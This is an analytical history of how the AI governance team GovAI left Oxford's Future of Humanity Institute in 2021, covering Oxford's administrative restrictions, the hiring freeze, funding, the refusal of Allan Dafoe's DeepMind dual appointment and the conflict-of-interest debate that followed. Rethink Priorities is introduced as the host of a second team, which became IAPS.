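# How two AI governance teams left their host institutions: GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2021–2023

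## The two teams and the institutions that housed them

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) study how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence. GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University, until it left in 2021. IAPS grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a think tank registered in the United States, and launched under its own name in 2023.

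Each move was a spinout, in which the team separated from its host and took its own name and leadership. The host is the larger institution that employs a team, holds its money and is legally responsible for it. A spinout may or may not create a new legal entity. GovAI left Oxford before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. IAPS launched after that release, when governments had become far more interested in AI. A rise in either team's influence could therefore come from its independence, or from a surge in demand that would have benefited the team even if it had stayed with its host.

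### AI governance in the late 2010s

AI governance is the study and design of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, wrote one of the field's first research agendas, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). It described the task as devising global norms, policies and institutions that would make advanced AI beneficial, where "advanced" meant substantially more capable than the systems of 2018. Dafoe later widened the term in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, to cover the norms and institutions themselves as well as the research and policy work that tries to improve them.

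The neighbouring field of AI safety deals with the technical question of how to build a system that behaves as its makers intend. Governance deals with whether the people in charge of building it have the incentives, time and resources to act well. Dafoe gave a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He asked what the laboratory and governments should do, and what arrangement would stop rivals from racing it and skimping on safety. He also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave roughly a 10% chance that AI would beat humans at every task within a decade, though he warned that nobody had shown these respondents to be good forecasters.

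Dafoe called scholarly attention to all this "negligible". That was fair for extreme risks but less so for AI policy in general, since researchers were already writing a good deal about algorithmic bias and other unintended harms. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, similarly wrote in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that AI governance was at first a small team with its main foothold at FHI. Both men were describing their own workplace, but GovAI was certainly small, with five full-time researchers at the end of 2018.

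Philanthropists paid for most of the work. According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had started with none of these. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good. Effective altruists took much of their early method from global health, where the philosopher Toby Ord had shown that some programmes achieve many times more per pound than others. Many of them later applied the same reasoning to human extinction, and Dafoe named them among the intended readers of his agenda.

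Dafoe's group also received smaller sums from other funders. Elon Musk's support allowed the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to give $2 million to ten projects on keeping artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). The institute gave Dafoe's group $276,000. In 2018 the group also had support from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and a share in a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. By 2020 GovAI also thanked the European Research Council, a public body.

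### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about the future of civilisation. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. James Martin, a technology author and donor, provided its first funding through the Oxford school now named after him. In the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they worked on the ethics of human enhancement as well as on global catastrophes. AI became central to its work after 2010, and Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought attention and donors. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the faculty's history.

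At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Sandberg compared its method to a greenhouse. FHI would find a neglected topic early, show that researchers could make progress on it, attract people to it, and let it become independent once it could survive alone. On that account, a spinout was the normal end of a successful project. But he said GovAI left to escape bureaucratic restrictions. He called his history an "epitaph" and said it would not be unbiased. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

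### From a Yale research group to an Oxford centre

GovAI began in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale University, where Dafoe taught political science. According to the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*, his earlier research was on peace between great powers, including the role of reputation and honour in decisions to go to war. Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, was a founding member of the Yale group.

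Dafoe moved to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* had already listed AI strategy among its core research areas. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for two research assistants, travel and conferences, and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked in Oxford. It later recommended £323,646 to Oxford University for the same line of research. Both sets of gifts supported work that Dafoe led, but the universities were the legal recipients.

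In 2018 the programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, a name GovAI explained as a way of "signalling our growth". The core team grew from five researchers in 2018 to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, by which time it also had 21 affiliates and collaborators. It became FHI's largest team. When it opened a fellowship in 2019, more than 250 people applied and five got places.

The team took its framework from Dafoe's agenda, which divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI can do, and how soon), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics compete and bargain over it) and ideal governance (which institutions people would choose if they could). Three other works show the range of what the team and its collaborators went on to do.

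*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI within about five years to attack computers, people and political life. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI, Cambridge University and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and more than 50 news outlets covered it.

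A month later, Ding (2018) published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national AI strategy. He used his own translations of Chinese policy texts to argue against the view that a single top-down plan was winning China an arms race. His index of each country's share of world AI capability gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33, though he described it as a first-cut estimate.

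The third was a proposal for AI companies themselves. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, asked firms to promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share would rise like an income tax, from nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output to half of profits above 10%. A firm that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion a year. The promise would cost little when a firm made it, because few firms would expect ever to have to pay.

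These pieces sometimes reached policymakers and companies. Ding testified to the US Congress in 2019, GovAI sent recommendations to the European Commission in 2020, and by GovAI's account the windfall clause inspired an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. Most of the output was still academic. For 2020, the team counted two major reports and 15 academic publications, against five opinion articles and blog posts. Some of the academic work had no direct connection with AI. One article that year, in the journal *International Organization*, argued that women's suffrage helps to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Such work is expected of a professor of international relations but would probably not come from a think tank with a policy deadline. The 2020 output is therefore a useful baseline for judging what changed after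 the team left.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities was a different sort of host, a research charity with no university above it. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018 within the effective altruism movement. Its researchers compare ways of doing good across many causes, including animal welfare, global health and risks from new technology, and they write largely for donors and charities choosing between them. It had its own board and payroll, so it could hire without a faculty's consent. The AI governance team, which grew through 2022, was one of several departments.

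The two teams therefore had different things to gain from leaving. FHI's parent was a philosophy faculty with its own teaching and procedures and no particular stake in AI policy. Rethink Priorities shared its AI team's outlook and largest funder, but could not easily offer the team a home devoted to a single subject. An official in Washington who looked up the publisher of a paper on AI chips would find an organisation that also studied the welfare of shrimp and insects.

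### What independence consists of

"Independent" can mean several things, and a team may have some of them without the others. Five matter here.

| Part of independence | What depends on it | GovAI at Oxford in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who employs the staff | Pay, contracts, speed of hiring | Oxford University |
| Who holds the money | Whether the team can spend a grant once a donor has made it | Oxford University |
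| Whose board has authority | Who can replace the director or close the team | No board of its own |
| Who sets the research agenda | What the team studies and for whom | Largely Dafoe |
| Whose name is on the work | Who gets the credit and the blame | GovAI, FHI and Oxford together |

At Oxford, GovAI therefore had much of the last two and almost none of the first three. Sandberg recalled that FHI gave its subgroups "wide autonomy", and no source from these years suggests that the university interfered with what Dafoe's team studied. But GovAI's staff used the philosophy faculty's email addresses, and the team began to form a board only when it was leaving.

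The centre's name was not used consistently. O'Keefe and colleagues listed the centre, FHI and the university as their affiliations, in that order. The Oxford researchers among Brundage and colleagues signed as members of FHI, and the centre does not appear on the title page. GovAI still counted the report among its own work, saying that it and FHI had "incubated and largely prepared" it, and also listed a paper by Bostrom, FHI's director. The earlier totals therefore include work that belonged as much to FHI as to GovAI, which complicates comparisons of the team's output before and after 2021.

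Control of the agenda is also a matter of degree, since funders as well as hosts can shape it. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), a grant summary put online some years after the award, commits Dafoe's group to four lines of work: Chinese AI research and policy thought, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify international agreements, and the properties of AI that matter to states. Open Philanthropy's large grants to FHI came with far fewer conditions. A team that leaves its host but keeps one dominant donor has a new employer, though it may still need that donor's approval to survive.

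Legal independence also takes time and paperwork. A new organisation has to register as a charity, recruit trustees, open bank accounts and set up a payroll before it can pay anyone. Many teams avoid this, at least at first, by finding a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives money and employs staff on a project's behalf. Donors give grants to the sponsor, which sets the money aside for the project, signs the contracts, files the accounts and usually keeps a percentage as its fee. The project's director chooses the research and, in practice, most of the staff. But the sponsor's trustees remain legally responsible, so they can refuse a payment or a hire, and problems elsewhere in the sponsor can affect a project that had no part in them.

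After GovAI left Oxford, its sponsor was Effective Ventures, a charity group that includes the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team's money and employment contracts therefore passed from one larger institution to another in 2021.

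## How Oxford's administration limited FHI, 2018–2021

FHI had no legal existence apart from Oxford, so Bostrom and Dafoe needed other people's permission to start anything new. The university had to accept the donor's money, and the Faculty of Philosophy had to put it in an account FHI could spend from. Each new post had to fit the university's pay structure, and each candidate had to satisfy an appointment panel. If a project needed outside contractors, the university had to agree to hire them. A refusal at any of these steps could stop a project, and a long delay often did too.

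Most of the evidence about how this worked comes from FHI's side. Besides Sandberg's history, the main account is *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article by the journalist Tom Ough based on interviews with former staff. He expanded it into a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Ough sent the university detailed questions. It replied with the short statement it had issued when FHI closed in 2024, which says only that Oxford regularly considers how best to structure its research. The faculty's chair declined an interview. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published the article, discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest donor. The former staff mostly agree about what happened, but they can only guess at the faculty's reasons.

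### Getting money in

According to *Future of Humanity Institute*, Open Philanthropy's public record of the 2018 grant, FHI could receive up to £13,428,434 over three years. By January 2021, when it last revised the figure, Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810, or a little over £9 million at 2018 exchange rates. The remaining £4 million or so depended on appointments Oxford had yet to make.

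The committed money was also largely for people, so its usefulness depended on FHI's ability to hire. The largest parts funded a training programme for young researchers under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and staff for biosecurity and for the Governance of AI Program. The university's announcement, Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, also listed full funding for up to eight graduate students.

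Sandberg says that a large part of the grant stayed unspent. He gives no figure, and he does not separate money that Open Philanthropy held back from money that reached Oxford but went unspent. He attributes the underspending to the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and to the freezes it imposed later. The limited capacity can be explained without ill will, since an office set up to recruit philosophers would presumably have struggled to recruit for an institute of 40 people.

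The best-known complaint concerns a much smaller grant. FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get the grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, who dealt with the emails, confirmed the number in an online discussion of Sandberg's report and said it was no exaggeration. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg dates the grant or names the funder. The case was presumably extreme, since the administrators named a unit after it, but it shows that one of the delays came after approval, in transferring the money.

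The Covid case is more serious because FHI never received the grant. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the first wave of the pandemic. Sandberg writes that FHI's epidemic forecasting reached 10,000 users a day and supplied analysis to officials in several governments. Kulveit wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The expansion did not happen. According to Ough, bureaucracy would have made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for software engineers from outside the university. Kulveit blamed a mismatch between how fast the crisis moved and how fast universities process grants, and he worried that the same problem would arise with other risks FHI studied.

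Nobody knows whether those forecasts would have been accurate, or whether governments would have acted on them. The case still shows that being in a university most hinders projects that need new money, new people and outside suppliers within weeks, which handicaps any group that hopes to respond to events. Researchers who already had contracts could write what they liked as fast as they liked, as Dafoe's team did when it sent recommendations to the European Commission in 2020.

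### Hiring people who were not philosophers

Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels. According to Sandberg, in the institute's early years this limited FHI to hiring people whose work the panel could recognise as academic. He was hired this way himself in 2005, after explaining some neuroscience to members of the philosophy faculty. Such a panel can judge a journal article fairly well, but it is less obvious how it should assess a candidate whose best work is a briefing for a minister, or who has spent ten years in a government department.

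Sandberg also says that senior appointments were "nearly impossible" when the candidate's home discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, by which he means something like a postdoctoral post at an elite university. He says this rule affected minorities most and in some instances practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. These restrictions are awkward for AI governance, because the people who know about export controls, competition law or chip manufacturing are seldom philosophers and often not academics.

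Pay was another problem. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who came to FHI as an unpaid intern, did chores such as refilling the coffee machine, and later became a junior administrator on a salary that university rules kept very low. This was evidently Flynn, whom Bostrom names elsewhere as the Yale lawyer who volunteered for office work. Flynn later co-wrote the windfall clause. Such people came because they believed in FHI's mission, but FHI could not count on everyone being able to afford the job.

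Hiring was also slow. One former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI had lost a recruit because the faculty moved too slowly. Bostrom attributed the difference between the faculty and FHI to culture. In his caricature, the faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy, waits 40 years for that person to retire, and then hires a replacement. FHI wanted to change its research topics every few years, and its staff to match.

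Because dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", in Sandberg's words, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and let them run out if the person did not fit. Only about 30% of its hires were offered an extension. This let FHI take risks on unusual candidates. But as the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out in the discussion of Sandberg's report, few mid-career academics will give up a permanent post for a short contract, especially if they have families. FHI's own policy may therefore have caused some of its trouble in finding senior people.

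### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and from raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it came as a shock. FHI's staff had apparently foreseen the danger but not expected it so soon. Ough reports that at a 2019 staff brainstorming session on threats to the institute's survival, many suggested some form of "administrative headwinds" and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

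A shortage of money cannot explain the freeze. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £1,298,023 so that FHI could hire future members of Cotton-Barratt's programme. In 2021 it recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for early-career researchers, again through the university. The second grant suggests that the ban on fundraising had exceptions, or at least that the donor expected one. FHI also sometimes negotiated exceptions to the ban on hiring.

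The hiring freeze hurt FHI more than it would have hurt an ordinary department. Most of its staff were on contracts of two or three years, so it could shrink without anyone being dismissed. According to Ough, FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level by June 2022. Sandberg says it lost lead researchers and, in particular, a promising group of junior ones.

Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the faculty intended the freeze and related measures to stifle FHI's work. Their agreement shows how staff saw the measures, but it is weaker evidence of the faculty's intent, because they worked together and had no access to the faculty's deliberations. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its main donor, to press the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give it more autonomy. Staff said that this was badly received, which is plausible, since a faculty that already found FHI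 difficult was unlikely to welcome the donor bypassing it.

Open Philanthropy also tried a more practical remedy. It recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating costs and routed the money through Effective Ventures, GovAI's later sponsor, rather than through Oxford. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules and procedures were accumulating.

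### Which restrictions reached the governance team

Almost all of these stories are about FHI as a whole. Some have a firm link to Dafoe's team, and others have none.

| Case | Evidence that it affected the governance team |
| --- | --- |
| The 2018 grant | Open Philanthropy named the team as one of the main uses of the money. Nobody has published how much of the team's share went unspent. |
| The 308 emails | Flynn was in the governance programme at its launch. The grant could have been for any part of FHI. |
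| Senior hires from other disciplines | Dafoe, a political scientist, was Associate Professor in the International Politics of AI, according to GovAI. At least one such appointment therefore succeeded, and nobody has named a candidate whom the team lost. |
| Covid forecasting | None. |
| The freeze | The team still grew in 2020. In its report for that year, GovAI still expected to open fellowship applications in spring 2021 and mentioned hiring researchers. |

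Sandberg makes the most direct claim, that the team left to escape bureaucratic restrictions, but he does not say which ones. The team's own announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021), gives the immediate cause as the university's refusal to let Dafoe combine his post with a job at the AI company DeepMind. But it also says that the team had already considered setting up a non-profit, particularly because of the "much lower administrative overhead". The team planned to keep working with Oxford, so it had little reason to criticise the university more strongly in public.

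The announcement also lists five FHI staff, including Toby Ord and Ben Garfinkel, who were likely to play a prominent part in the new organisation, "pending university approval". Oxford's employees needed its consent even to help a group that had left. Many employers require the same, so this is weak evidence that Oxford was unusually strict, but it does show that the rules on outside work applied to named people in the team.

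The team grew by only about two people a year between 2018 and 2020, although it had a share of the 2018 grant and far more fellowship applicants than places. It could probably have grown faster with fewer administrative restrictions. However, Dafoe may have preferred a small group, and he could work with outsiders without putting them on Oxford's payroll, as he did with the team's many affiliates. The evidence indicates that Oxford made the team's work slower and more tiresome, but it is not enough to estimate how much larger the team would otherwise have been.

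### The faculty's case

The faculty had taken on legal responsibility for an institute whose aims it did not share. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". A policy report with 26 authors and wide press coverage counts for little by the faculty's standard. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for the institute. FHI also employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, and Ough writes that it had become larger than the faculty that housed it and attracted more money and attention. A faculty in that position has to supervise work it is poorly placed to judge, and takes the blame if something goes wrong.

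FHI was not easy to supervise. The university criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of the official email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI also once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These were minor lapses, but an employer has fairly good reasons to want official correspondence on its own servers and to know where its staff are travelling. Following up on the lapses also took administrators' time away from other work.

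Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who later helped to start a sister institute at Cambridge, dealt with the faculty for four years. He wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he guessed that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship had contributed more than anything else to the final outcome. He thought he had partly repaired relations with the faculty, at least for a while, which implies that its officials responded when someone made the effort. He also disliked FHI's habit of praising administrators for working absurd hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary.

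Flynn, who had also dealt with the faculty, disagreed, concluding that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Ó hÉigeartaigh left well before the freeze and called his view of the outcome a prediction. He acknowledged that by the later years the animosity might have been too deep to fix. Both accounts can be right about different periods. If FHI wasted its goodwill in the early 2010s over things that did not matter to its research, it would have had none left when it wanted to triple in size.

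Cotton-Barratt, who held a senior post at the time, made a similar criticism. He resigned in August 2021 and wrote Bostrom a letter, which he shared with staff and some allies. In it he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, did not care to invest in communication with his staff, and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university, which had harmed the institute. Ough, who has read the letter, calls its tone gentle. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and this dismayed FHI's staff. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said that it set FHI back "administratively by about a year".

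The letter came months after the freeze began, so it could not have caused it, but it is evidence about the years before. Cotton-Barratt had no obvious motive to excuse the faculty, because his own programme was among the first to suffer when FHI could no longer take on new scholars. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who is much more hostile to FHI's work, made nearly the same point about Bostrom. She told Ough that one might want stubbornness in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute that has to navigate politics.

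Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty. Several times, he writes, it made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would come across. He adds that it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. These admissions deserve more weight than his complaints because he plainly sympathizes with FHI.

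Even so, the offences that anyone has described are minor, and a ban on hiring and fundraising is a severe response to them. Chappell called the fundraising freeze "extremely unusual". A general lack of interest in AI does not explain it. In February 2021, while FHI could not freely recruit, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy launched another research centre, the Institute for Ethics in AI, with a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman that Oxford had announced in June 2019. The Global Priorities Institute, which shared much of FHI's outlook but produced more conventional academic work, also outlasted FHI in the same faculty. The faculty may have favoured philosophers, or the new centre may have used up administrative capacity that FHI would have needed. It seems clear that the faculty could house research on AI and on the long-term future when it recognised the work as philosophy and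 found the people easy to deal with.

### What Oxford provided

FHI's staff got a lot from the university in return for the paperwork. They had no duty to teach, which is rare for academics, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Bostrom deserves some of the credit, since he tried to shield researchers from distractions. But this freedom depended on the university's willingness to let salaried people think about the far future for years at a time. Bostrom acknowledged this in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints. He complains of "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules" and then says that FHI's oddities were "shielded from ridicule" among the scholarly gowns.

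Oxford also gave FHI standing. Eight people from FHI, including Dafoe, were invited to present to the UK Parliament, and Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. The quality of their work presumably helped, but an Oxford affiliation also makes it easier for strangers to get a hearing, especially when their subject sounds like science fiction. Being at Oxford helped with recruitment too. FHI could offer scholarships to doctoral students already at the university, and it drew them from law, engineering, computer science and medicine.

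Cotton-Barratt later said, in the discussion of Sandberg's report, that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford and paid it back over time with interest. If he is right, Oxford's prestige helped most at the start. In 2017 few people had heard of AI governance, and Dafoe's programme had no track record. By 2021 the programme had published widely cited reports and had its own reputation, so it needed the university's less.

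FHI's senior staff discussed moving into one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university altogether. According to Ough, they valued the connection with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up. The governance team would lose less by leaving, because most of the people it counted as members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

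## GovAI's departure from Oxford, 2021

GovAI announced in June 2021 that it was leaving Oxford, and it relaunched as a non-profit on 28 October. Markus Anderljung, then its project manager, wrote the announcement for the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. In June the new organisation was little more than a placeholder website and a mailing list, and when the EA Newsletter carried the news in July, the team was still forming a board and raising money. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022), is therefore too early in dating GovAI's independence to June.

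Some of the start-up money came that month from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to people working on risks to humanity's future. The team had applied for $257,000 for three months of Anderljung's salary, legal and other expenses, and the first two hires' pay. Another funder covered $80,000 and the fund gave the remaining $177,000, according to *July 2021*, the fund's report on that month's grants (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021).

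The application proposed a more modest change than the one that followed. The non-profit would focus on building the field by bringing researchers together, holding conferences, and offering scholarships and prizes. Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel would lead it jointly. The AI governance researchers at FHI would form a separate research group under Garfinkel, so much of the research would have stayed at Oxford.

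By October the plan had changed. GovAI announced the relaunch on Twitter on 28 October and posted a longer account on the EA Forum the next day, promising to keep its research largely the same and do more field-building. Garfinkel now led the organisation alone as acting director, while Dafoe became president, advising and working on some research projects. Garfinkel also remained a research fellow at FHI, GovAI's old host, and for a time still led the AI governance team there.

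GovAI did not explain why it ended joint leadership. Dafoe may have had less time, since he was now running DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance. Public criticism of his dual role may also have contributed.

In GovAI's annual report for 2021, published on 5 January 2022, Garfinkel wrote that the team had completed its departure from Oxford. He credited most of the work to Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, who over several months had arranged a fiscal sponsor, redesigned the management structure, built a website and raised money. Garfinkel called managing the transition the team's main priority for the year. It took considerable effort for a group with about ten core members, before the move could bring any of the administrative savings they hoped for.

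### Two explanations for the departure

According to Anderljung, the team left because the university would not let Dafoe combine his Oxford post with a senior role at DeepMind. The university also told the team that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on him keeping that post. Taking the DeepMind job would therefore end the centre in its existing form.

Bergal and her colleagues at the fund gave the same reason, writing that Dafoe's DeepMind role prevented him from heading the centre within the university. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they worked from GovAI's application and the fund shows its reports to grantees before publishing them.

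Sandberg, by contrast, gave the faculty's restrictions as the reason and did not mention the DeepMind job alongside them. He knew FHI well, but he was not one of the governance team's leaders and was writing three years later, after the faculty had closed his institute. The departure fits his account of FHI's "gradual suffocation", which may have led him to give the restrictions too much weight.

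The two explanations are compatible if each is only partial. Anderljung also mentioned that many team members were outside Oxford and that the team had earlier been interested in a non-profit, expecting less administration and more room to expand. The restrictions Sandberg had in mind may have included the refusal of the dual appointment. Anderljung attributed the refusal to "the university" and Sandberg blamed the faculty, but neither identified the office that made the decision.

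The job offer explains why the centre could not go on as before, but not fully why the team built a new organisation. Garfinkel was already at FHI and could lead a research group there, as he did. The team could have given up its status as a centre, let Dafoe go to DeepMind, and carried on as one of FHI's groups. Researchers content with Oxford's administration would have had good reason to choose that option, because it required no new board, sponsor or payroll.

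GovAI's activities after leaving support Sandberg's explanation. In the annual report, Garfinkel wrote that leaving had made the team more flexible in hiring, fundraising, operations and developing new programmes. The faculty had frozen both hiring and fundraising at FHI. When it relaunched, GovAI was recruiting a chief of staff and research fellows, and taking applications for a summer fellowship. According to Bergal and colleagues, FHI had cancelled its own summer research programme that year. They did not give the reason, and the pandemic may have been responsible.

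The timing does not show why the team left. The freeze began in 2020 and the announcement came in mid-2021, so a team that wanted to escape the freeze might have left at about the same time even without an offer from DeepMind. But the team had considered setting up a non-profit before and had not done so. Most likely, Oxford's administration had made the team willing to leave and the refusal of the dual appointment made it act, so Sandberg's version is incomplete but not wrong.

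If Oxford had agreed to the dual appointment, Dafoe's team would probably have stayed for a while, since Anderljung presented the move as a response to the university's decision. It would then probably have faced the same freeze that shrank the rest of FHI. It might have lost people one at a time, or left a year or two later, when AI policy was a much larger field and a new organisation would have had more competitors.

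Oxford has not given its reasons for the refusal. It may have been applying an ordinary rule about outside employment, or it may have thought that someone paid by an AI company should not run a university centre on how to govern such companies. A critic of GovAI soon raised the second concern in public.

### The team, the board and the money

The new GovAI looked a lot like the old one. Besides Garfinkel and Dafoe, the core team had eight members:

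| Person | Role at the relaunch |
| --- | --- |
| Markus Anderljung | Head of policy and research fellow |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Applied research lead |
| Alexis Carlier | Head of strategy |
| Noemi Dreksler | Survey researcher |
| Anton Korinek | Lead on the economics of AI |
| Anne le Roux | Operations manager |
| Robert Trager | Strategic modelling team lead |
| Eoghan Stafford | Strategic modelling researcher |

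Toby Shevlane was due to join soon as a research fellow. GovAI also listed 18 affiliates, including Jeffrey Ding, Cullen O'Keefe and Carrick Flynn, who had written some of its best-known work at Oxford. The core team had nine people in 2020, so leaving Oxford had not yet made it noticeably larger. Only one listed post was devoted to operations. Garfinkel wanted a chief of staff because he was still doing most of the work he hoped to hand over.

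Some of the team's money had never gone through Oxford. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $253,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for Trager and Barnhart's work on AI governance. The Initiative, an American charity that supports university research groups, also had a wider collaboration with GovAI and FHI. Outside charities could therefore ease some of the constraints on a university team, but they could not give it a board or let it hire under its own name.

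GovAI raised a total of $3.8 million in 2021 to support its work in the following years. In the annual report, Garfinkel thanked Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor, but did not say how much each gave. The EA Forum entry gives a rough idea, with totals up to July 2022: almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a little more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and just over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the money listed, but its true share was somewhat lower because the entry leaves out at least two donors.

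The advisory board had five members: Dafoe; Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder; Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner and McCauley were also directors of OpenAI. The board could only advise at this stage, because the fiscal sponsor's trustees held legal authority.

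After the split, GovAI's office was in the same Oxford building as FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and its new sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Staff could still talk to their former colleagues over lunch, which made the break easier for them, and GovAI kept some of the benefit of being at FHI without the faculty's paperwork. Bergal had worried that the team would lose the academic prestige that helped it recruit. She thought GovAI had done the most good by training people, some of whom might not have joined a body outside academia. But she hoped its reputation and remaining links with FHI would make up for the loss.

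### The dispute over DeepMind

A forum user called ofer objected to the announcement, asking whether GovAI would go on studying how states should regulate AI companies. DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and regulation could affect Alphabet's share price. If a DeepMind employee helped to lead GovAI, ofer argued, the centre would have a severe conflict of interest in anything it did or avoided doing on regulation.

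The objection drew on GovAI's own research agenda, which included questions about what legal tools a state could use to control or close AI companies, and when a state should step in. It also covered how companies were likely to regard their government's involvement and what they could do about it. A company in DeepMind's position would have an obvious interest in the answers.

At first ofer also said that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price. In January 2022 ofer withdrew the claim as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", but kept the main point. The correction makes little difference to the argument, because even without such a duty, an employee can have a conflict of interest when the employer pays their salary and would prefer some findings to others.

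Anderljung agreed that GovAI had to manage such conflicts, and said it would continue to study regulation. He described most of its past work as fairly foundational. He wrote that its policy work had been cautious, and had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation, or praised particular companies. His examples included the windfall clause, a review of the US government's powers over AI, and GovAI's submission to the European Commission.

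This was a fair description of much of the work, but it did not answer the objection. The worry was partly about what GovAI might avoid, and a habit of not taking sides would suit a company that hoped to escape regulation. GovAI had also built its record while Dafoe worked only for Oxford, so that record could not show how the centre would behave once he worked for DeepMind.

Anderljung also wrote in his reply that over the previous one or two years GovAI had begun to produce more research with fairly concrete advice for policymakers. He said this was because the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some of the staff were interested in policy. The move towards policy had therefore started at Oxford, well before ChatGPT, and leaving the university cannot have been its original cause.

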